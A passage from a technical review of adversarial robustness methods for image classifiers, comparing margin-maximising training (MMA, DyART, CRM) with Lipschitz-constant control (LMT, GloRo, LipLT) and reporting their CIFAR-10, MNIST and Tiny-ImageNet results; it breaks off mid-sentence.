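The rival class with the highest score can change abruptly, which makes the gradients unstable. Ding and colleagues therefore replace the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores. This moves the boundary to the points where the softmax gives the correct class a probability of one half. A class with more than half the probability always has the highest score, so this soft boundary is never farther from the input than the real one. The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the smoothed loss, so step 4 can use ordinary cross-entropy.

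Step 4 includes the original inputs because the first version of MMA, which trained correct examples only at the boundary, made the loss very flat around the data. This made it harder for projected gradient descent to find the boundary. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one such network classified 53.7% of test images correctly under attacks that followed its own gradients. Its accuracy fell to 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added perturbations made against other networks, so some of its apparent robustness came from the first attacks working less well. A network also trained on the original inputs scored 50.2% and 47.2% on the same two tests.

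### What a fixed budget does to small margins

Ordinary adversarial training uses one budget ε for every example and lowers the worst loss within that distance. Ding and colleagues prove that the effect on an example's input margin depends on how ε compares with that margin. If ε equals the margin, an update that lowers the worst loss cannot reduce the margin. If ε is smaller, such an update raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink.

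When ε is larger than the margin, the attack crosses the boundary to a point that the network misclassifies. Training might cut the wrong class's lead at that point from 3 to 2, but this does not determine where the lead first rises above zero on the way there.

This suggests that adversarial training may neglect the examples closest to the boundary. To check, Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of them had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.

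It also suggests that a large budget should cause the most trouble at the start of training, when nearly all margins are small. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 reached a clean accuracy of only 10.9%, close to chance for ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget steadily from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%.

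### MMA on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a 28-layer residual network and ℓ∞ attacks. For each test image and budget, Ding and colleagues ran ten attacks on the network itself and tried 310 perturbations made against other networks. The image counted as robust only if all 320 failed. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that has separate terms for accuracy and robustness. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves.

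| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Mean over eight budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 22.5% |
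| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 23.7% |

The eight budgets run from 4/255 to 32/255. MMA's clearest advantage is that its main setting, d_max, needs little tuning. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while doubling the budget of adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16. MMA with d_max at 32/255 was also much more accurate against the larger attack than adversarial training at 8/255, with similar clean accuracy. But TRADES did better than MMA at the two smaller budgets and on average, and MMA led by less than one point at 16/255.

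Ding and colleagues also measured distances directly, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean distance was 0.09 for standard training, 1.09 for MMA with d_max = 3, and 1.19 for adversarial training with ε = 2.5. Adversarial training therefore produced a larger mean distance than MMA, even though it never measures the margin and MMA is designed to maximise it. However, the adversarially trained network classified only 65.2% of the unperturbed images correctly, against 81.2% for MMA.

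On MNIST, the results depended on the norm. In ℓ2, MMA with d_max = 6 beat adversarial training with ε = 4 on both mean distance (2.76 versus 2.53) and clean accuracy (97.7% versus 91.8%). In ℓ∞, adversarial training with a gradually increasing budget did slightly better than MMA. Ding and colleagues suspect that this task is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

### DyART and the motion of the boundary

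MMA's theorem leaves open what happens when one update has to serve many examples. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, studied this by calculating how fast the boundary moves relative to each input. The speed is the rate at which the input margin changes during training:

speed = (rate of change of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point) / (size of its gradient with respect to the input).

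A positive speed means the input is becoming more robust. Like the approximation above, the formula divides by the slope, so the same improvement in logit margin moves the boundary farther where the network is flatter.

Xu and colleagues applied the formula to a single step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They started from two partly trained networks, one with no robust accuracy and the other with 42%. The step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the first network, and to 29.4% of them in the second, even though it used those images as training data. Ding and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that margins smaller than the training budget, like these, will grow.

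To reduce this conflict, Xu and colleagues developed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). It adds a cost for each input margin R to the ordinary cross-entropy:

h(R) = (1/α) · exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls at a decreasing rate as the margin grows, so enlarging a small margin reduces it more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. The parameter α controls how strongly the loss prioritises small margins, and examples with margins above r₀ do not contribute to the loss.

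Gradient descent needs the derivative of this cost function with respect to the weights. Xu and colleagues derive it from the speed formula for both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. MMA uses the same direction for each example but leaves out the slope in the denominator, so it weights the examples differently from the true margin gradient.

DyART also uses a soft boundary, because finding the nearest point on the exact boundary takes a separate gradient calculation for every class at each search step, while the soft version needs only one. Xu and colleagues multiply the logits by five before the softmax (a temperature of 0.2), which brings the soft boundary closer to the real one than MMA's is. They start with ten epochs of standard training, since the margin loss applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

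DyART reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues took a single training step with each method, starting from the network without robust accuracy. Among images with margins below 4/255, the boundary moved towards 29.2% with adversarial training and 15.3% with DyART.

### DyART under AutoAttack

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a network as deep as Ding and colleagues' but with more channels. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets. The DyART row with r₀ = 16/255 uses Xu and colleagues' main setting, with α = 3. The other DyART row comes from their tests of different settings and uses α = 5.

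| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.7% | 79.1% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| DyART, r₀ = 16/255 | 85.6% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, r₀ = 32/255 | 81.5% | 75.6% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 26.3% |

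DyART's main setting had 1.5 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. At that budget it was within half a point of TRADES and had higher clean accuracy, but TRADES was slightly better at the two largest budgets. Raising r₀ to 32/255 put DyART ahead at those two budgets but lowered its accuracy on clean images and against small perturbations. Although DyART works directly with distances, the choice of r₀ still determines which budgets benefit.

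On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, DyART had the highest clean accuracy of the methods tested (49.7%) and the highest robust accuracy at every budget. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training.

MMA did much worse here than in Ding and colleagues' experiments. At 8/255 it was 9 points behind adversarial training, whereas in their experiments it was slightly ahead. The attack, the network and parts of the training procedure all differed, so the cause isn't clear. Still, the result weakens the claim that maximising margins by itself beats adversarial training.

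Giving more weight to vulnerable points also explains little of DyART's success. With α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an example at the boundary has only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold. When Xu and colleagues set α to zero, which weights all margins below r₀ equally, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.8%, compared with 54.7% in the main setting. Setting α to 8 raised clean accuracy to 86.4% but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 53.9%. Most of the gain over adversarial training must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as using a separate distance for each example.

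The gain also requires much more computation. In a timing test on a smaller network, one training step took 46 milliseconds with standard training, 531 with adversarial training and 1,171 with DyART using 20 search steps. Training on ten million extra images from a generative model raised DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 by 9 points to 63.9%, a much larger gain than the choice of method produced.

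### Minimum and average margin

Each training example has its own input margin, so "maximising the margin" can mean several things. Support vector machines maximise the smallest margin in the training set, while MMA maximises the average, up to its cap.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that standard training can increase the minimum margin while reducing the average margin. Their clearest example is a linear classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the boundary with the largest minimum margin. Wu and Yu saw the minimum margin rise towards that limit, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making errors on the training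 set.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90% of one class lies at (4, 0) and the rest at (0, 1), with the other class at the mirror-image points (−4, 0) and (0, −1). A nearly vertical boundary can be 3.98 from the large groups and 0.1 from the small ones, an average margin of about 3.6. The boundary with the largest minimum margin is 0.97 from every point. Training that moves from the first boundary to the second protects the few hardest points but makes most of the data far more vulnerable.

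Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where they had to estimate the margins from gradients sampled around each image. The two quantities need not conflict in a symmetric dataset, and Wu and Yu don't claim that they always do. But their results help explain why standard training can produce very accurate networks with tiny typical margins.

They then added a term that rewards the average margin. Since they could not optimise distances in the input space directly, they maximised distances in the network's last hidden layer and used an orthogonality penalty, like the one in Parseval networks, to keep the earlier layers from stretching the input. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the estimated average margin was 0.17 with standard training, 0.45 with the orthogonality penalty alone and 0.54 with both terms. In this network and two MNIST networks, most of the increase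 came from the orthogonality penalty, which controls the Lipschitz constant, even though the paper argues for maximising margins explicitly.

Their method also did better than Croce and colleagues' linear-region method when both used the same small network. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, its robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 53.8%, compared with 39.4% for the linear-region method. That comparison leaves out provable robustness, which Croce and colleagues' method was designed to improve.

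Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images whose margins exceed that budget, so neither the average nor the minimum margin determines it. Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained network with ε = 2.5 had a larger average margin than their MMA network with d_max = 3. Yet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network classified 55.6% of images correctly, against 64.2% for MMA, because many of its images had no margin.

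### Boundary points that may not be the nearest

MMA and DyART both depend on finding the nearest boundary point, but the point an attack finds may not be the nearest. The distance to that point is only an upper bound on the input margin. If a nearer point exists, training may push away the wrong part of the boundary. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot guarantee the shortest perturbation, and point out that ordinary adversarial training cannot guarantee finding the worst-case perturbation either.

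Xu and colleagues checked whether the boundary points they found were at least locally the nearest. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest shift in any coordinate, so an attacker can shift every other coordinate by the same amount without increasing the distance. At the nearest boundary point, any coordinate that has moved less than that should therefore have almost no effect on the logit margin. With 100 search steps on the exact boundary, about 85% of the points found met this condition and passed two simpler tests. With 20 steps, the number used in training, hardly any met this condition. DyART applies only the simpler tests, which 95% of its points pass. Its margin gradient is exact only at a point that is at least locally the nearest, so in practice it is approximate.

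An imperfect search also makes the final robustness figures uncertain. Ding and colleagues' MMA network with d_max = 32/255 kept 30.0% accuracy at 16/255 under attacks on the network itself. Adding perturbations made against other networks reduced that to 18.9%. The same addition changed the result for adversarial training at 16/255 by only 0.3 points. Ding and colleagues argue that misleading gradients are unlikely to be the cause, because an attack that does not use gradients found no new adversarial examples among the first 100 test images. But 100 images is a small sample, and the perturbations made against other networks had already exposed many failures that the direct attacks missed.

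A network trained with MMA or DyART may have large input margins, but unlike a 1-Lipschitz network, it needs a separate verification method to prove them. Croce and colleagues' method is a partial exception, because the linear regions give exact distances or lower bounds. Training can also maximise a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the input margin, instead of the distance to the nearest point that an attack found.

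## The case for tying the margin to the Lipschitz constant

Methods that enlarge the input margin directly must search for the decision boundary, and they can't rule out a closer boundary in directions the search missed. Limiting the Lipschitz constant gives a provably robust radius, but that radius can be close to zero because a smooth network may score its top two classes almost equally. A third group of methods tracks the Lipschitz constant during training and uses a loss that requires the logit margin to be large relative to it.

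### The margin condition

A correct prediction cannot change within a distance of M(x)/(√2·L). Requiring this radius to be at least ε and multiplying both sides by √2·L gives

M(x) ≥ √2 · L · ε.

A perturbation of length ε can shrink the correct class's logit margin by at most the right-hand side. At ε = 36/255, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2, and one with L = 50 needs 10.

Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't help a network meet the condition, because both sides change by the same factor.

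A bound in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) implies that the factor √2 becomes 2^((p−1)/p) when inputs and scores are both measured in the ℓp norm. This factor is 1 for ℓ1.

A loss built on this condition may penalise examples that are already robust but that the Lipschitz bound is too loose to certify.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues turned the condition into a training method, Lipschitz-margin training (LMT). The user chooses a target radius c, and each training step works as follows:

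1. Compute the logits for a batch of images.
2. Estimate an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant from the current weights, using one step of power iteration per layer.
3. Add √2·L·c to every logit except that of the correct class.
4. Apply the ordinary loss to the altered logits, and differentiate through L as well as through the logits.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, the other two classes have logits of 3 and 1, and L is 2. With c = 0.5, the other two logits rise by 1.41, to 4.41 and 2.41, and the correct class still leads. With c = 1, they rise to 5.83 and 3.83, so the loss is computed as if the image were misclassified, even though the network classifies it correctly. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss by raising the margin, lowering L, or both.

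The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. But a very large c makes constant functions optimal, since a network that ignores its input has L = 0. This is an extreme case of the over-regularisation that large budgets can cause.

LMT made the certificates much tighter on the small convolutional network that Tsuzuku and colleagues had used to measure the slack in Lipschitz bounds. The computed bound fell from about 40 times the estimated global constant to 1.42 times, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius is slightly larger than the median perturbation DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification in the network without Lipschitz control.

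The guarantee is much weaker in ℓ∞. An attacker who shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.036 uses up an ℓ2 budget of 1.02. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had certified more than 94% of examples at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 with the same network, using a method that needed far more computation.

A second experiment compared LMT with methods that control only the weights, using a 16-layer residual network and photographs of house numbers. The attack was Carlini–Wagner with 100 steps and no restarts. The last three columns give empirical robust accuracy.

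| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| LMT | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The two Lipschitz penalties did no better than ordinary weight decay, while LMT more than doubled robust accuracy at 0.5 and lost two points of clean accuracy. This seems to support adding a margin requirement, but LMT also includes batch normalisation in its Lipschitz bound, whereas in the other networks batch normalisation could cancel the effect of the penalties. Tsuzuku and colleagues named both differences but did not test them separately, so part of LMT's advantage may come from controlling the constant properly rather than from the margin requirement.

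The guarantees for this larger network were also modest. LMT certified a radius of at least 0.029 for more than half the test images. With a modified architecture and c = 0.1, the median certified radius exceeded 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

### The hinge form

The simplest loss for the margin condition is a hinge, which Brau and colleagues write as

max(0, √2·L·ε − M(x)).

The hinge loss measures how far the logit margin falls short of the requirement, and it is zero once the example meets it. Brau and colleagues describe LMT's loss as a smooth version of the hinge loss. With two classes and a target radius of ε, LMT's cross-entropy equals log(1 + eᵘ), where u = √2·L·ε − M(x) is the shortfall. For a shortfall of 3, the hinge loss is 3 and LMT's is 3.05. When the margin exceeds the requirement by 2, the hinge loss is 0 and LMT's is 0.13, so increasing the margin further still reduces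 LMT's loss slightly.

The hinge loss also penalises the Lipschitz constant L. If a share p of the training examples falls short of the required margin, a small drop in L with the margins unchanged lowers the average loss by √2·ε·p times that drop. The penalty therefore gets stronger as the budget ε grows and weakens as more examples reach the required margin. An ordinary Lipschitz penalty has a fixed strength and keeps flattening the network even when every example already has a large enough certificate.

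Training a 1-Lipschitz network can leave the constant at its limit of one and adjust only the margins. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert use a version of LMT's loss for such networks that subtracts an offset, typically √2·ε, from the correct class's score and divides the logits by a temperature. As *LiST* (2026) points out, this division is equivalent to dividing the Lipschitz constant by the temperature, so the temperature also affects how tight the limit is.

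### GloRo's "not certified" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the margin condition into the classifier's output. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Let j be the class with the highest ordinary score, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of class i's score alone. The extra output is

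z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε).

This adds to each rival's score the most it could gain relative to class j, assuming the rival's score rises and class j's score falls as fast as their bounds allow. If z_j is still higher than every adjusted score, the network predicts class j, and no perturbation of size ε can change the underlying prediction. Otherwise the network outputs "not certified".

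For example, suppose the two classes score 3 and 1 and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 2. At ε = 0.4, the extra output is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the network certifies the prediction. At ε = 0.6, it is 3.4, and the network abstains.

Training can use ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of outputs, where "not certified" is never the correct label. For the loss to be low, the logit of the correct class y must exceed z_⊥, which means it must lead the logit of each rival class i by at least (K_i + K_y)·ε. GloRo therefore includes a margin requirement, as LMT does, although it is often grouped with methods that control the Lipschitz constant.

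Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two parts, modelled on TRADES:

cross-entropy of the ordinary outputs + λ · (difference between the enlarged and ordinary predictions).

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. TRADES measures robustness with perturbations found by an attack, and the attack may miss some that cause errors. GloRo's extra output has the opposite problem, because it can reject predictions that are robust.

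Leino and colleagues prove that GloRo's use of a global constant need not limit the result, even though a network may be steep only in places far from the data. If a classifier can certify a finite set of points at radius ε using local constants, then another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and can certify them all using its global constant.

The proof starts with the fact that two robust points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their ε-balls would share a point that would have to receive both predictions. One can then divide the input space by nearest data point and draw the decision boundary wherever neighbouring regions have different predictions. The distance to this boundary serves as the score, and it changes by at most one per unit of distance everywhere.

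This also answers part of the case against Lipschitz limits. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the score gap had a slope of 1000 near zero, so inputs at −4 and 4 had certified radii of only 0.01. The new classifier, whose score gap is x, has the same boundary and makes the same predictions, but certifies the full distance of 4. A small global constant therefore does not require a smaller input margin on a finite set of points. The theorem does not show that training can find the better function, that the computed bound will be close to the true constant, or that new images will get the same protection. Leino and colleagues raise the first two problems themselves.

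A global bound saves a lot of computation because one calculation after training serves every input. Leino and colleagues reported that their method, GloRo, reached a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, several points above earlier methods. However, Brau and colleagues note that later work found errors in GloRo's reference certifier.

### Certified radius maximisation

LMT and GloRo check whether an example meets a chosen radius, while certified radius maximisation (CRM), from Fazlyab and colleagues, rewards the radius itself. CRM starts from the same idea as DyART, which penalises small input margins, but it uses a formula to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin instead of searching for the boundary.

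For an image of class y and a rival i, let L_yi be a Lipschitz constant for the gap between their scores, z_y − z_i. The rival needs a perturbation of at least (z_y − z_i)/L_yi to catch up. The smallest of these distances is a certified radius:

R(x) = min over i ≠ y of (z_y(x) − z_i(x)) / L_yi.

A rival with a score below the second-highest can set the certified radius. If one rival is 2 behind and its gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1, closing that gap takes a perturbation of at least 2. If another is 3 behind but its gap has a constant of 6, a perturbation of 0.5 might be enough, so the certified radius is 0.5. The formula based on the whole network would give at most 2/6, or 0.33, because it divides the smallest gap by a constant at least as large as the largest L_yi.

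Since R is a ratio, a 1% increase in the relevant gap raises it by about as much as a 1% reduction in the gap's Lipschitz constant, so training can increase R through whichever change is easier.

Just as MMA smooths the highest rival score, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth function:

R_soft(x) = −(1/t) · log( sum over i ≠ y of exp(−t · (z_y − z_i)/L_yi) ).

R_soft never exceeds R and is at most log(K − 1)/t below it, where K is the number of classes, so a larger t makes it more accurate. For CIFAR-10, Fazlyab and colleagues set t to 5, which allows an error of up to 0.44, about three times the budget of 36/255. R_soft can therefore be negative for an image even when R is well above the budget. R_soft is mainly useful for giving training a signal from every rival class, and they compute the final certificates with R.

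The loss is

average cross-entropy + λ · average of g,

where g applies only to correctly classified examples. It equals −R_soft if R is at most r₀, and zero otherwise. As in MMA and DyART, examples beyond the threshold no longer affect the margin term. Fazlyab and colleagues set r₀ somewhat above the test budget, at 2.2 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. They found no significant benefit from a strictly convex cost function like DyART's, which fits the evidence that DyART itself gains little from giving extra weight to small margins.

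CRM training uses no attacks, but it needs to start with a warm-up of ordinary training, which lasted one epoch on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. Without the warm-up, networks reached much lower accuracy or did not train at all.

### Penalising the whole network's constant

A simpler alternative is to raise the average logit margin while penalising the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector:

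minimise −M + λ · L.

In an appendix, Fazlyab and colleagues argue that this acts less directly on the input margin. In ℓ2, no pairwise constant L_yi exceeds √2·L, so

input margin ≥ R(x) ≥ M(x)/(√2·L).

Raising M and lowering L improves only the last and weakest of these quantities. In the earlier example of a classifier with scores 100x and 99x + 1, the gap between the scores has a slope of one, but L is about 141. A penalty on L would mostly reduce the slope that both scores share, which has no effect on the boundary.

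Adding the terms also brings back the rescaling problem. Depending on the sign of λ·L − M, training can lower the objective just by scaling up all the scores or by shrinking them towards zero.

These arguments compare bounds and objectives, not trained networks. The closest experiment kept CRM's loss but replaced each pairwise constant with √2·L. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 64.2% to 63.2%. When Fazlyab and colleagues instead used the sum of two per-class constants, as GloRo does, it fell to 56.5%. This is surprising because the per-class sums were the tighter bound on a network trained with CRM, averaging 18.3 compared with 23.4 for √2·L. The practical benefit of pairwise constants therefore looks small on CIFAR-10, though these tests used a single random seed. None of them used the additive objective, so the appendix's main argument remains untested.

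### The LipLT bound

CRM's certificates are only as good as its bounds on the constants. Fazlyab and colleagues developed a bound called LipLT that is never larger than the product of the layer norms and is usually much smaller. It uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, which means that one can split it into a linear part and a smaller remainder:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The remainder has a slope of at most 1/2 in either direction. For a network W₁·ReLU(W₀x), this gives

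L ≤ ½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so it accounts for whether the layers stretch aligned directions. The second term is half the ordinary product bound.

LipLT gives the exact Lipschitz constant for the absolute value network from the first section, which has a true constant of 1 and a product bound of 2. The product of the network's two weight matrices is zero, so the first term of LipLT is zero. The second term is half the product bound, so the total is 1.

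For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues apply the split at every layer. This requires the norms of products of consecutive weight matrices, whose number grows with the square of the depth. They calculate these norms in parallel on a graphics processor, which keeps the running time roughly proportional to the depth. For plain stacks of layers, LipLT gives the same value as an earlier bound by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, but in a form fast enough to use during training. The fast version works only for the ℓ2 norm.

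On the MNIST network trained with CRM, the product bound put √2·L at about 2,760. LipLT reduced this to 420, and applying LipLT to each pair of classes gave an average constant of 64. At a budget of 1.58, the pairwise product bound certified barely 1% of the test images on this network, compared with 63% for LipLT.

### CRM and GloRo on three datasets

Fazlyab and colleagues trained convolutional ReLU networks with seven layers for MNIST, eight for CIFAR-10 and ten for Tiny-ImageNet. They took the results for competing methods from earlier papers, choosing networks of similar size where possible. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD).

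| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0% |
| | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| | CRM | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| | CRM | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Standard | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
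| | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| | CRM | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

On MNIST, CRM leads GloRo by 13 points in certified accuracy. But Leino and colleagues reported 63% for GloRo on the same dataset and at the same budget, which would leave the two methods almost level. The size of the lead depends heavily on which GloRo network CRM is compared with.

The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing. CRM's certified accuracy was almost 6 points higher than GloRo's, though its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower. CRM also had slightly higher certified accuracy than several larger 1-Lipschitz networks. The best of these, a medium-sized network with almost orthogonal layers, reached 63.8%.

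The order reverses on Tiny-ImageNet, where GloRo's certified accuracy was 4.4 points higher and its clean accuracy 11.5 points higher. Fazlyab and colleagues call their result "on par with the state-of-the-art", which is generous given these figures. One likely reason for the gap is the number of classes. The 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, so they applied LipLT only up to the second-to-last layer and multiplied the result by a simple norm for the last layer, which gives a looser bound.

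The PGD figures are less reliable than the certified ones, because the baselines come from other papers and the attacks may have differed. In Fazlyab and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, the network trained with λ = 5 had a certified accuracy of zero, and they say such networks trained only for ordinary accuracy. Yet it kept 73.6% accuracy under their attack, compared with 32.5% for standard training in the table. Either the weak margin term produced a lot of robustness that the bound could not certify, or their attack was weaker than the one used for the baseline. Their attack took 100 steps of size 0.001. If that is each step's ℓ2 length, an attack starting from the original image could move it by at most 0.1, far short of the MNIST budget of 1.58.

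### What the comparison leaves open

CRM and GloRo both combine Lipschitz control with a margin requirement, so comparing them cannot show whether adding that requirement helps. They differ in the form of the loss, the constants they use for each pair of classes, and how they bound those constants.

Fazlyab and colleagues also tested CRM without LipLT, its improved bound. With the product bound and pairwise constants, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.7%, nearly 4 points below GloRo's, and clean accuracy was only 62.3%. CRM's advantage on that dataset therefore depends on LipLT. They did not report results for GloRo trained with LipLT, so GloRo might gain as much from the tighter bound.

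A network also adapts to the bound used in its training. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained with the product bound, that bound ended up close to LipLT because training had removed most of its slack. LMT had the same effect. But removing slack from a crude bound restricts the weights in ways that robustness does not require, which would explain why CRM lost more than 12 points of clean accuracy when it used the product bound.

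Isolating the effect of the margin requirement would require an experiment that uses the same network and Lipschitz bound with and without the requirement. The LMT experiment on house numbers comes closest, but the methods it compared handled batch normalisation differently.

### Limits that the CRM paper states

Fazlyab and colleagues note that several settings need manual tuning, that pairwise bounds take a lot of computation for deep networks or many classes, and that global constants can make the certificates too small.

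λ is very hard to tune. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 0% at λ = 5, 64.2% at λ = 15 and 59.7% at λ = 50. On Tiny-ImageNet, raising λ from 100 to 130 increased certified accuracy from 0% to 17.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 24.4%. The threshold r₀ matters less, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 cut clean accuracy by 8 points and certified accuracy by 3.

Local Lipschitz constants could give larger certified radii. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a bound that holds only within a given distance of each test image. Its certified radii were on average 6.14 times those from a trivial bound. Some of that improvement may come from combining the layers more accurately rather than from restricting the bound to a smaller region.

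Using local constants may help much less when training has already lowered the global one. In the small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained with LMT, the estimated global constant was only 1.02 times the local one, compared with 1.13 times without Lipschitz control. Most of the remaining slack came from the computed bound on the global constant, which was still 42% too high.

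## Whether a smaller Lipschitz constant moves the decision boundary

A network's input margins depend only on where its decision boundary lies. Its Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of its scores and on how steep they are at inputs no attacker can reach from a real image. The constant can therefore fall without the boundary moving. Critics of Lipschitz control argue that this happens often enough to make a small constant a poor target.

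### Dividing every logit by L

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that dividing all the logits of a network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with a constant of one. This doesn't change which class scores highest at any input, so the decision boundary, the clean accuracy and every input margin also stay the same.

The certified radius doesn't change either. In the first section's example, a logit margin of 2 and L = 4 gave a radius of 2/(√2·4), or about 0.35. Dividing the logits by 4 reduces the margin to 0.5 and the constant to 1, so the radius is 0.5/√2, which is still about 0.35.

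For every fragile network with a finite Lipschitz constant, there is a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary that is just as fragile. Béthune and colleagues also showed that 1-Lipschitz networks can learn very complicated boundaries. They trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and another to reproduce a nearly fractal boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake.

They prove that for nearly any two-class classifier, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same predictions. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certificates are exact, because the size of the score at x is the distance from x to the boundary. Other 1-Lipschitz functions with the same boundary certify at most that distance. So for a fixed boundary, the choice of score function affects how much robustness one can prove,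 but not the actual robustness. Brau and colleagues make the same distinction with a linear classifier, which is easy to certify but still fragile if its input margins are small.

The scale of the logits also helps explain why ordinary networks have such large Lipschitz constants. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the cross-entropy and doubles the constant without moving the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the training loss of an unconstrained network approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit, because the scores of differently labelled images must move infinitely far apart while the distances between the images stay fixed.

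Rescaling a finished network's outputs doesn't move its decision boundary, but scale matters during training because the loss depends on the size of the logits. In a two-class 1-Lipschitz network with a single score, the score at x cannot exceed the distance from x to the boundary. If the loss rewards a higher score than that, scaling up the outputs can't produce it, so training has to move the boundary away from x. A limit on the Lipschitz constant can therefore enlarge input margins indirectly, by an amount that depends on the loss and its temperature.

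### From large layer norms to a changed prediction

Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, show that the first two steps can fail in the usual argument that large layer norms make a network less robust. A network with large layer norms does not always have a large global Lipschitz constant, and a large global constant does not always mean a large local constant near the images. The third step of the argument is that a large local constant makes the scores change so sharply around an image that the prediction changes.

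For the first step, they prove that a ReLU network can have layer norms as large as one likes and a Lipschitz constant of zero. A simple example is

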